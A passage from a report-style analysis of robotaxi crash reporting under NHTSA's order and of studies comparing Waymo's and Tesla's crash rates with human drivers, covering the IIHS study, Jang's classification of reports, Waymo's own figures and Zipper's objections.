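Incidents without contact usually don't count as crashes and aren't reported. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT, 2026) suggested giving priority to incidents that delay emergency crews, buses or trains, stop traffic, or require someone to come and move the car. NHTSA didn't adopt this suggestion either. Two months later, its administrator complained to developers about cars obstructing emergency crews, a problem the order is poorly suited to detecting.

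#### Minor collisions in which someone else hits the robotaxi

The 2025 amendment dropped the reporting requirement for crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi and the damage is $1,000 or less. Virginia objected that these crashes can be early signs of a known problem, that the cars sometimes brake abruptly for no reason. The state motor vehicle administrators' association, AAMVA, made a similar objection in its *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), arguing that a car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect even if the other driver caused it. But AAMVA overstated how much the amendment had removed. It thought a crash had to be reported only if the damage exceeded $1,000 and the robotaxi was the one that hit something, when either condition is enough.

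NHTSA replied that after thousands of reports it had found "fender benders" less useful than other crashes, and that it still receives reports of more severe ones, such as those with an injury or an airbag deployment. A single report of a minor crash probably is less useful, but many together could show that people keep hitting a fleet's cars from behind at low speed. Companies no longer file those reports, so nobody can use them to find such a pattern.

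The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to stop collecting reports of minor damage altogether. It noted that a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair on a car with many sensors. If so, the $1,000 reporting threshold could make the same light tap reportable on a Waymo, with its lidar and radar, but not on a Tesla that has only cameras.

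#### Where the crash happened

The form covers the type of road, its surface and what the car hit. It doesn't require details such as signal timing or congestion, and NHTSA refused to add them. The larger problem for studying hills, bends and missing lane lines is that the public files often lack the exact location, which a researcher could use to look up the slope and the markings. Otherwise, the researcher has to rely on the company to have mentioned them in the narrative. IIHS said it couldn't see why NHTSA withholds road names when other crash databases include them.

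#### Usable records

The files also contain many records that researchers have to discard. IIHS excluded a quarter of the unique records it examined because the incident wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then set aside 78% of the rest as milder than the crashes people normally report to the police, which left about one record in six. IIHS asked for a single, current record per crash and a label showing which reporting rule applied. NHTSA said only that it would consider better ways to present the data, although a clean list of crashes would probably cost the companies very little.

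### Three answers a company can keep confidential

A company may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information:

- the name or version of the automated system
- whether the car was inside its operational design domain
- the narrative

NHTSA's lawyers decide whether each confidentiality claim is justified, but the information stays hidden until they do. A company can therefore keep a crash narrative out of the public files for a time by filing a proper claim.

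For a crash on an unfamiliar road, these may be the three most useful answers on the form. If a robotaxi hits a barrier on a road its operator had ruled out, the failure may lie in how the car recognizes its limits. If the road was approved, the car failed at a task the operator had promised it could do. TxDOT questioned whether operating outside the approved domain should count as confidential. AAMVA asked NHTSA to add a question about the domain to the form, and NHTSA replied that the form already has one. Virginia reports that the answer is often missing from the public version, which may explain AAMVA's request.

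Hiding the narrative can also make other answers uninformative, because companies sometimes fill in a field with "other (see narrative)". Virginia asked for unredacted reports on crashes within its borders. Without exact dates and places, it can't match the reports to police records to check whether companies are leaving crashes out. NHTSA said that federal law forbids it from sharing confidential or personal information with states.

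Consumer Reports (2026) argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. IIHS wanted NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole narratives. NHTSA answered that it already limits confidentiality claims to three fields and will keep reviewing them.

#### What Tesla's narratives contained

Tesla at first claimed confidentiality for its robotaxi crash narratives, so outsiders could see that one of its cars had hit something but not how. Outsiders can now read the narratives. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by an analyst critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without.

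In five of the 43 reports, a remote employee was driving the car when it crashed. Four of those narratives describe a robotaxi that had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the employee took control. The fifth gives no reason for the takeover. In two of the five, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the narrative and not in the driver field, so a search of that field alone would miss both cases.

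Tesla also filed all five with its automated system "verified engaged". That might be consistent with the order, which only requires the system to have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but a reader can't tell from the entry whether software or a person was steering at impact. IIHS had asked NHTSA to record the level of automation in use just before impact and to distinguish remote driving from remote advice. NHTSA replied that it can find out the level during an investigation, and did not address the second request.

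Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports by Waymo and Zoox, which fits Waymo's statement that its staff never drive its cars in real time. Motorhead takes the Tesla cases as a sign that Tesla's cars need a human driver in situations the software can't handle, and the crash narratives support that for at least four occasions. The narratives can't show how common remote driving is, because nobody has to report remote driving that goes well.

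#### Crashes a company doesn't hear about

Consumer Reports called the definition of "notice" a significant weakness, because a company that doesn't collect crash data from its cars may never learn of a crash. It cited Ford, whose BlueCruise system is Level 2. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted the company a month later. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company that can monitor its cars to detect their crashes.

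NHTSA kept the definition and stressed that notice can come from any source. That doesn't quite answer the objection, which was about companies that don't look for crashes. The gap matters much less for robotaxis, because their operators watch them continuously, but it matters a great deal when comparing a robotaxi fleet with privately owned cars running Level 2 software, since the private cars' crashes may be missing from the files.

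### What 2,450 reports show about the kinds of crashes

Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate for every operator, but crash reports can still show what kinds of crashes their cars have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the kinds of crashes in all the reports on automated driving systems (ADS) from 2021 to August 2026.

Jang started with 3,773 filings. Many were updates or second accounts of the same crash, and others described incidents in parking lots, cars under manual control, or events that weren't crashes. Excluding these left 2,450 incidents. For comparison with human drivers, Jang used NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. Its data end in 2024, so the comparison covers only 828 of the incidents. The comparison includes no Tesla robotaxi crashes because that service began in 2025.

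Identifying the driverless crashes took some care because companies recorded them differently. When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "None" as the driver, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A search for "None" finds 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Adding the remote category gives 576, of which 79% are Waymo's, so the results are mostly about Waymo either way.

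A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used each narrative to classify the crash by the types in the police data. Because companies report many scrapes that no driver would report to the police, Jang filtered the automated-vehicle crashes in two ways. One filter kept crashes with at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other kept crashes that the model, using written criteria, classified as ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Jang reports a difference only if it appears under both filters.

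#### Fewer run-off crashes and fewer bad left turns

Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole or leaving the road, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes with human drivers. The driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the filter and the weighting.

The other type was *turn-across-path* crashes, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, with a ratio between 0.23 and 0.46.

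The single-vehicle result bears most directly on winding and unmarked roads, where a car that misjudges the edge tends to crash alone. The result is encouraging, but it measures the share of crashes that involve only one vehicle, not how many happen per mile. If other drivers often ran into the back of a robotaxi, its single-vehicle share would fall even if it left the road as often as human drivers do. Jang notes that studies of Waymo's crashes per mile found reductions in similar types of crash, which makes that explanation less likely for Waymo.

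The single-vehicle finding is also less sensitive to the language model's mistakes than the turn-across-path finding. Jang could check the model's single-vehicle labels against the form, which lists what the car hit. The model had found all 59 single-vehicle crashes and wrongly added some others, so correcting it makes the driverless share even smaller. No field on the form identifies turn-across-path crashes, so Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which must overstate the number. With this count, the ratio was 0.57 to 0.82 in the simple comparisons, but 1.24 and 1.35 when Jang weighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive. Driverless cars therefore probably have a smaller share of turn-across-path crashes than human drivers, but this is not certain.

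#### Who hits whom

In rear-end crashes serious enough to pass the first filter, the driverless car was behind about once for every eight times it was in front. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each crash has one driver in front and one behind. Jang's method, *quasi-induced exposure*, uses how often a car is hit to estimate how much it is on the road, then compares that with how often it hits another car.

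The method fails if a robotaxi's driving, such as abrupt braking, makes other drivers more likely to hit it. Virginia's comment cites a 2021 study that found other vehicles hit automated cars from behind at five times the national average rate. Jang sees no sign of this bias, because robotaxis hit from behind were standing still at impact no more often than human-driven cars were. That check would miss a robotaxi that was still braking when it was hit. But even if the fivefold figure applied in full, Jang's ratio would rise only from 0.12 to about 0.6, still below the human baseline of 1.

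#### Tow trucks and empty seats

Tow-aways are a poor measure of how severe a robotaxi crash was. Among the 2,450 crashes in Jang's data, a tow truck took only the automated car in 791 and took the other vehicle in 159. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since the automated car is usually stationary when another vehicle hits it.

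The results depend heavily on which tows count as a sign of severity. If every tow counts, 1,052 of the crashes look serious, compared with 384 if only tows of the other vehicle count. Under the first definition, crashes involving reversing are ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, while under the second, none remain. AAMVA had praised the tow-away trigger as a reliable stand-in for severity, but the trigger also puts lightly damaged robotaxis on the five-day track with the worst crashes. NHTSA expects more than half of its roughly 5,400 reports a year on automated cars to come in on that track.

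Empty cars distort the figures in the other direction. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang counted as serious, against 66% of the human ones, but in 52% of the driverless crashes the car had no passenger who could be injured. The form doesn't ask about occupants directly, so Jang used a question about seat belts that has "no passenger in vehicle" as a possible answer. Among driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, 44% involved an injury, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent advantage. The estimate is rough, since it rests on 80 crashes with passengers aboard, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

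#### The company writes the story

Jang instructed a language model to identify which car hit the other from the points of contact alone, ignoring blame. In 26 crashes, the form's contact fields implied that the automated car did the hitting, but the model's answer, based on the narratives, matched in only 7. Operators write these narratives, and their framing seems to have led the model to identify the other car instead. Jang therefore used the contact fields for the rear-end analysis. The narratives may sway human readers in the same way, including journalists who quote them without checking the form's other fields.

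The narratives also leave things out. The form named a police agency in 512 crashes, but in 237 of these the narrative didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to them. A count of police-reportable crashes based only on the narratives is therefore likely to be too low.

### Whether the order will last

The order runs until April 2028, three years after its latest amendment. It has a separate OMB approval, most recently granted on March 6, 2023, for three years. On March 4, 2026, two days before that approval ended, NHTSA announced a request for an "extension" in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). By May, the agency was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Companies don't have to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a long gap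 could weaken the order. OMB does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, but companies have kept filing, and the public files include crashes from as late as September.

NHTSA also plans to make the order permanent through a regulation. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a note from the law firm Honigman, reported that the agency intended to publish a proposal in November. In the May 2026 notice, NHTSA was still "planning" the rule and gave no date.

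A regulation would require public comment, which would reopen the questions that NHTSA declined to consider in May. Carmakers say NHTSA should have used that process from the start. Their alliance also wants to shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in the European rules, and to end reporting for Level 2 systems. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for confusion about who is driving. With a five-second window, a company could leave out a crash if a remote employee had taken over ten seconds earlier, which is the kind of crash that Tesla's narratives revealed.

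### What California collects

California's regulators collect information that NHTSA leaves out. As Virginia noted in its comment, California requires operators to report both their incidents and their mileage. The Public Utilities Commission's count of collisions has no $1,000 threshold. That count and the mileage reports allowed outsiders to see that Waymo's collision rate in the state fell in the third quarter of 2026.

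The commission's filings also cover stops for remote assistance. Trouble in a test car is usually measured by *disengagements*, when the software gives up control or the person on board takes over. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so a stop for remote assistance is the closest equivalent. A low figure isn't necessarily a good sign, though, because a car may not request help if its software overestimates what it can handle.

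California's data also have gaps, such as redacted trip counts, and they do not cover the states where most of Tesla's robotaxis run.

The federal government may eventually override state reporting rules. NHTSA says it aims to replace what it calls a patchwork of state requirements, and the carmakers' alliance wants a national system that would prohibit separate state and local reporting. Virginia warned that weaker federal reporting would instead lead more states to write their own rules. If a permanent federal rule displaced California's without requiring mileage reports, outsiders would lose their best regular source for comparing a robotaxi fleet's collisions with the distance it drives.

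## How robotaxi crash rates are compared with those of human drivers

To compare a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers, researchers need the fleet's crash reports, its mileage and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same streets. This estimate is called the *human benchmark*, and a badly chosen one can make the fleet look several times better or worse.

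### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison depends most on location. On its safety website, Waymo puts human drivers' rate of injury crashes at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with the same crash rate in both cities would look more than three times as good in San Francisco. Rates also differ within a city, so Waymo weights its benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most.

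The human and robotaxi figures should also cover the same years and the same kinds of road. If the robotaxis stay off freeways, the human figures have to exclude freeway driving, because people crash less often per mile on freeways. Ideally, the human figures also leave out heavy trucks and motorcycles.

The robotaxi and human crash rates must also count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts crashed vehicles, because its crashes with other cars are divided by its own miles only. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 instead of the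 3.3 makes the fleet look about 75% worse relative to human drivers than it is.

The hardest part is deciding which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that an ordinary driver would forget by the evening. Federal estimates suggest that about 60% of human crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, never reach the police. Researchers have three main ways to deal with this:

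- They can raise the human count. If police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, dividing the police figure by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true number. The 32% is a national estimate, though, and may be wrong for a particular city.
- They can count only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag. This leaves far fewer crashes to analyze.
- They can discard the robotaxi crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, which takes judgment.

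Waymo mostly uses the first two. IIHS, which insurers fund, chose the third.

### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They started with the reports that all companies had filed under NHTSA's crash-reporting order and had 736 left after removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify.

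The three researchers then read each crash narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no well-known name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the researchers thought a police report unlikely. Two of the three had to agree on each answer; otherwise they settled it by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They treated every maybe as a yes, which raises the robotaxis' crash rate.

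Of the 159 crashes that passed, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's cars had driven 49.96 million miles, which gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. For the human rate, the researchers used police-reported crashes from state databases and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration, leaving out interstates and freeways. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

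#### How much depends on the coding

Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes, and the result changes a great deal with the number that count:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those coded "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every report | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

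The last row isn't a fair comparison, because the human figure leaves out minor scrapes, but it shows why the coding matters. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate if 203 of its crashes counted, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of 308 crashes, or 45%.

An error that large is unlikely. Teoh and colleagues checked whether each company's report mentioned the police. It did for 68% of the yes crashes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes, and so they argue that they probably counted too many crashes. The percentages don't quite support that, because they work out to about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. The check is hard to interpret, since police may take an interest in a minor scrape when one of the cars has no driver. Even so, raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below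 the human one.

Jang's language model used the same kind of narratives and classified 26.8% of the crashes as yes or maybe, while IIHS classified 21.6% that way. If the same proportional difference applied to Waymo's crashes, its rate would be 61% lower than human drivers' instead of 68% lower.

#### Which crashes became rarer

For unmarked and winding roads, the most relevant figure is the number of single-vehicle crashes. Waymo had 4, which is 85% fewer than the about 27 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Unlike Jang's finding, which is a share of crashes, this is a rate per mile. "They have never run off the road into trees," Teoh said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

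Waymo had 14 crashes known to have injured someone, compared with about 74 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. In seven more Waymo crashes, nobody knows whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be about 72%.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, when human drivers would have done so about 21 times. Other drivers also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but this difference could be due to chance, because its uncertainty range runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. News reports, including the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*, have given the 40% figure without that range. Chance could also explain the one bad result by crash type, a rate of crashes with cyclists 19% above the human rate. That result comes from three crashes, and the true rate could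 be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

### The four cities

The national headline hides large differences between cities:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
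| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.555 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The IIHS press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the Austin figure as 4%, and the paper gives it as 3%. The exact difference is 3.6%, and the paper's figure seems to have been calculated from rounded rates. Neither figure means much, because both are based on two crashes. An exact Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which over 555,000 miles gives 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate might have been anywhere from one-eighth of the rate for Austin's drivers to nearly four times that rate. With one fewer crash, Waymo's reported rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with one more, 55% higher.

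The result is also consistent with Waymo driving as well in Austin as elsewhere. At its crash rate in the other three cities, it would have had about a 15% chance of two or more crashes in 555,000 miles. Its cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and Waymo reports that their rate of injury crashes there is 84% below that of human drivers. IIHS used a different measure, but Waymo's figure is much better evidence about Austin because it covers 38 times the mileage.

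San Francisco's result is less certain than a count of 25 crashes would imply, because the human crash rate is also uncertain. Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. California's crash records also often lacked coordinates, so IIHS had to match many crashes by place name. IIHS puts the human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. The two benchmarks probably differ mainly because Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars drive. IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city, while Waymo finds 90% fewer. Waymo has the lower crash rate by either benchmark, but how much lower depends on which benchmark is right.

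The federal mileage estimate for Phoenix fell by nearly a fifth in 2024, while San Francisco's rose by more than a quarter. Teoh and colleagues think these changes may reflect a data error or a change in reporting, but they say their checks showed no substantive effect on the results.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have published the same kind of comparison several times. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. Their next peer-reviewed paper, published in 2025 in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 79% fewer injury crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists other results from that paper, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

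The latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 183. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against an expected 72 for human drivers. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65, which settles the question about cyclists that IIHS could not settle with less data.

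Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggests that the cars are probably even safer than the comparison shows, because many human crashes go unreported. This partly double counts unreported crashes, since Waymo's injury benchmark already includes the 32% correction for them. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks include no such correction, so the argument could apply to them.

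IIHS and Waymo share more data than the two sets of results might suggest:

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | Waymo's reports to NHTSA | Waymo's reports to NHTSA, plus police reports for serious injuries |
| Robotaxi miles | Waymo | Waymo |
| Human crashes | State police-report databases | State police-report databases |
| Human miles | Federal figures by urban area | State figures by county |
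| Crashes that count | Those a reasonable person would report | Those with an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment |
| Period | 2021–2024 | All driverless miles to June 2026 |

IIHS took its mileage from the 56.7-million-mile paper, so the two studies cover mostly the same driving. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on how Waymo sorts crashes or chooses a benchmark, but it doesn't verify Waymo's reports and mileage, which both studies use.

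In June 2025, Waymo refocused its website on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The company's reason is sound, because human data on minor crashes are poor and serious crashes matter more. But the choice also makes the reported reductions larger, since Waymo's first study found a much smaller reduction in police-reported crashes than in injury crashes. Waymo still publishes comparisons for minor crashes, but only in a downloadable file.

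### Objections and replies

#### Roads and speeds

Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, but 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in those areas happened on freeways. IIHS excluded freeways from both the Waymo and human data, so the comparison is fair for other streets but doesn't cover freeways. The comparison on Waymo's website also covers only surface streets.

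Differences in speed limit among surface streets are harder to account for. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. At least a fifth of the human drivers' crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. This could mean that Waymo's cars are very good on fast roads, or that they rarely drove on them. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit for either group, so IIHS couldn't adjust for the difference.

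#### Empty cars

Empty cars make the injury figures look better here, as they did in Jang's study. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with someone aboard.

Crashes of empty cars injure people less often, but this effect is too small to explain the result. If they had injured people as often as crashes of occupied cars, Waymo's rate would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%, counting unknown injuries as injuries on both sides. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

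#### Mileage from the company

Only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and overstating the total would lower its crash rate. But the 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles, not the reported 50 million. A regulator or auditor could check the total against the cars' odometers, and a threefold exaggeration would be difficult to hide from California, which requires its own mileage reports.

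#### The average driver as the standard

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that beating this average doesn't by itself make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. The average is the right standard for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a comparison with careful drivers.

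#### Claims data

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from miles driven by people.

A study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims have an advantage over police reports because people have the same reason to claim against a robotaxi as against a human driver. But these were liability claims, which other people make against the vehicle's insurer. They leave out the cost of repairing a Waymo and its sensors, so they answer only part of NAMIC's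 question.

### Zipper's case that the question is still open

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) makes the best-known argument for caution. Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, published it six months before the IIHS study, in January, when Waymo had driven about 127 million miles.

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for testing automated vehicles, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of their safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Anyone can download the list of crashes and the miles driven in each small area, but the downloads contain no video or sensor recordings, so outsiders still depend on the company's account of each crash. The IIHS study has since answered Liu's complaint about bias, but not his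 complaint about raw data.

Zipper writes that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though the company wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated from the miles driven and the deaths that Waymo's death rate was higher than the average American driver's, which is about one death per 80 million miles.

This calculation is weak in two ways. At the national rate, a fleet would average 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles and would have two or more nearly half the time, so Waymo's record is ordinary. The calculation also compares deaths with crash involvements. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the Waymo figure counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The IIHS data give a comparable human figure of about 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100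 million miles on surface streets in Waymo's four cities. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two.

Zipper is right that neither version settles the matter. Raifman and Philip Koopman both said that Waymo hadn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agreed. Koopman estimates that it would take around two billion miles. Zipper also criticizes Waymo for combining deaths with serious injuries. Waymo answers that counting serious injuries without deaths would make a car that killed people outright look safe. That justifies the combined category, but not the lack of a separate count of deaths, which Waymo says it intends to add.

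Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that safety figures mean little without details of the staff who help the cars remotely. Waymo's crash rate already covers the cars and their remote staff together, which is what matters to a passenger. But it can't show how the cars would perform with less help, which is important if the fleet grows faster than the staff.

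Zipper argues that safer cars could still lead to more crashes by increasing traffic. If robotaxis were 20% safer and total driving rose by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 20% is hypothetical. Waymo replies that driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out its advantage, but this figure is too low. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, the driving that robotaxis replace could grow to five times its original amount before crashes returned to their old level. Zipper's point is stronger for trips that people would otherwise have made by train or bus, because trains and buses are already very safe.

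Zipper shows that robotaxis haven't been proven to reduce deaths and that fewer crashes per mile doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes overall. The IIHS study makes the broader claim in Zipper's title harder to defend. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than average drivers on the surface streets where they operated.

### What can be said about Tesla

Tesla's crash rate is much harder to estimate, because the company publishes its mileage only irregularly. The first estimates covered cars with safety monitors. In January 2026, Electrek divided about 500,000 miles, read off a chart in Tesla's earnings report, by the crashes in NHTSA's files and got one crash per 55,000 miles. By February, the files held 14 crashes. A new estimate used 800,000 miles, which EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) explains was extrapolated from roughly 700,000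 paid miles through November.

Both totals look doubtful. Electrek had put the November figure at 500,000 miles, and Robotaxi Tracker lists a company total of only 650,000 miles for January 28. At 650,000 miles, the 14 crashes would come to one per about 46,000 miles.

News reports then turned one crash per 57,000 miles into several different comparisons with human drivers:

| Human figure used | Expected crashes in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
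|---|---|---|
| One per 500,000 miles (police-reported crashes) | 1.6 | about 9 |
| One per 229,000 miles (Tesla's figure for minor collisions) | 3.5 | 4 |
| One per 200,000 miles (with an estimate of unreported crashes) | 4 | 3.5 |

Fortune (2026) used the first two. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) added the third and warned that the figures don't measure the same thing.

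The first comparison is the worst because its human rate, one crash per 500,000 miles or 2 per million, is about the national rate for crashes, not for crashed vehicles. The IIHS figure for Austin's drivers, 3.48 per million miles, is a better benchmark. It gives 2.8 expected crashes, so Tesla's 14 would be five times the expected number. But that still compares every crash Tesla reported with only the human crashes reported to police. In the IIHS study, 19% of the reported crashes with a driver aboard were serious enough to count. If the same share applied to Tesla, fewer than three of its 14 crashes would count, and its rate would be about the same as that of human drivers.

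The true share is probably higher, because since June 2025 companies have not had to report some of the most minor crashes. The data are therefore compatible with a crash rate anywhere from about the same as that of human drivers to five times as high. Tesla was also withholding its crash narratives at the time, so nobody could analyze its crashes as IIHS did Waymo's. The monitors presumably prevented some crashes, which further complicates the comparison.

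Tesla's driverless record is more informative. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles through September 2026, or about 12 per million. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, even though companies then had to report more kinds of minor crash. Tesla's rate therefore looks higher than Waymo's, although the two fleets drove in different years and mostly in different cities.

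Whether Tesla's cars did better or worse than human drivers again depends on how many of the 24 crashes were serious. Austin's drivers would have had about 7 police-reported crashes in two million miles, so Tesla's cars did worse if more than 7 of the 24, or 29%, would normally have been reported to the police. In the IIHS study, that share was 17% for Waymo's driverless cars and 37% for Cruise's, so Tesla's cars could have done better or worse than human drivers. Tesla's crash narratives are now public, and three people could probably classify all 24 in an afternoon.

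There were 15 driverless crashes in August and September, compared with 9 from May to July. Motorhead says that crashes "surged", but mileage grew faster. Tesla's totals imply that the crash rate fell from roughly 20 per million miles up to the end of July to roughly 10 per million in the next two months. With so few crashes, the drop may be due to chance, but the robotaxi figures don't support the claim in Motorhead's title that the cars are becoming less safe.

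On July 22, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents," according to Fox Business, though its driverless cars had already had about six reportable crashes in May and June alone. Waymo's published rates include every crash of a given severity, regardless of fault, and Tesla would have to count its crashes the same way for the two companies' claims to be comparable.

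## Whether good results on familiar roads carry over to others

Waymo's low crash rate was measured on the surface streets its cars have driven so far. Whether it would hold on a steep lane with no center line, or in a city where the cars have just started driving, depends partly on how many of the miles behind that rate were driven in places like these, and operators don't publish that number.

### An average over different roads

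A fleet's crash rate is an average of its rates on each kind of road, with more weight for the kinds it drives most:

R = Σ w_k r_k

Here w_k is the share of the fleet's miles driven on road type k, r_k is the fleet's crash rate on that type, and Σ is the sum over all road types.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose robotaxis have 1 crash per million miles on marked streets and 10 on unmarked hilly ones, while human drivers have 4 and 5. The comparison then depends on the mix of roads:

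| Share of miles on unmarked hilly streets | Robotaxis | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.18 | 4.02 | 71% lower |
| 37.5% | 4.375 | 4.375 | none |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 22% higher |

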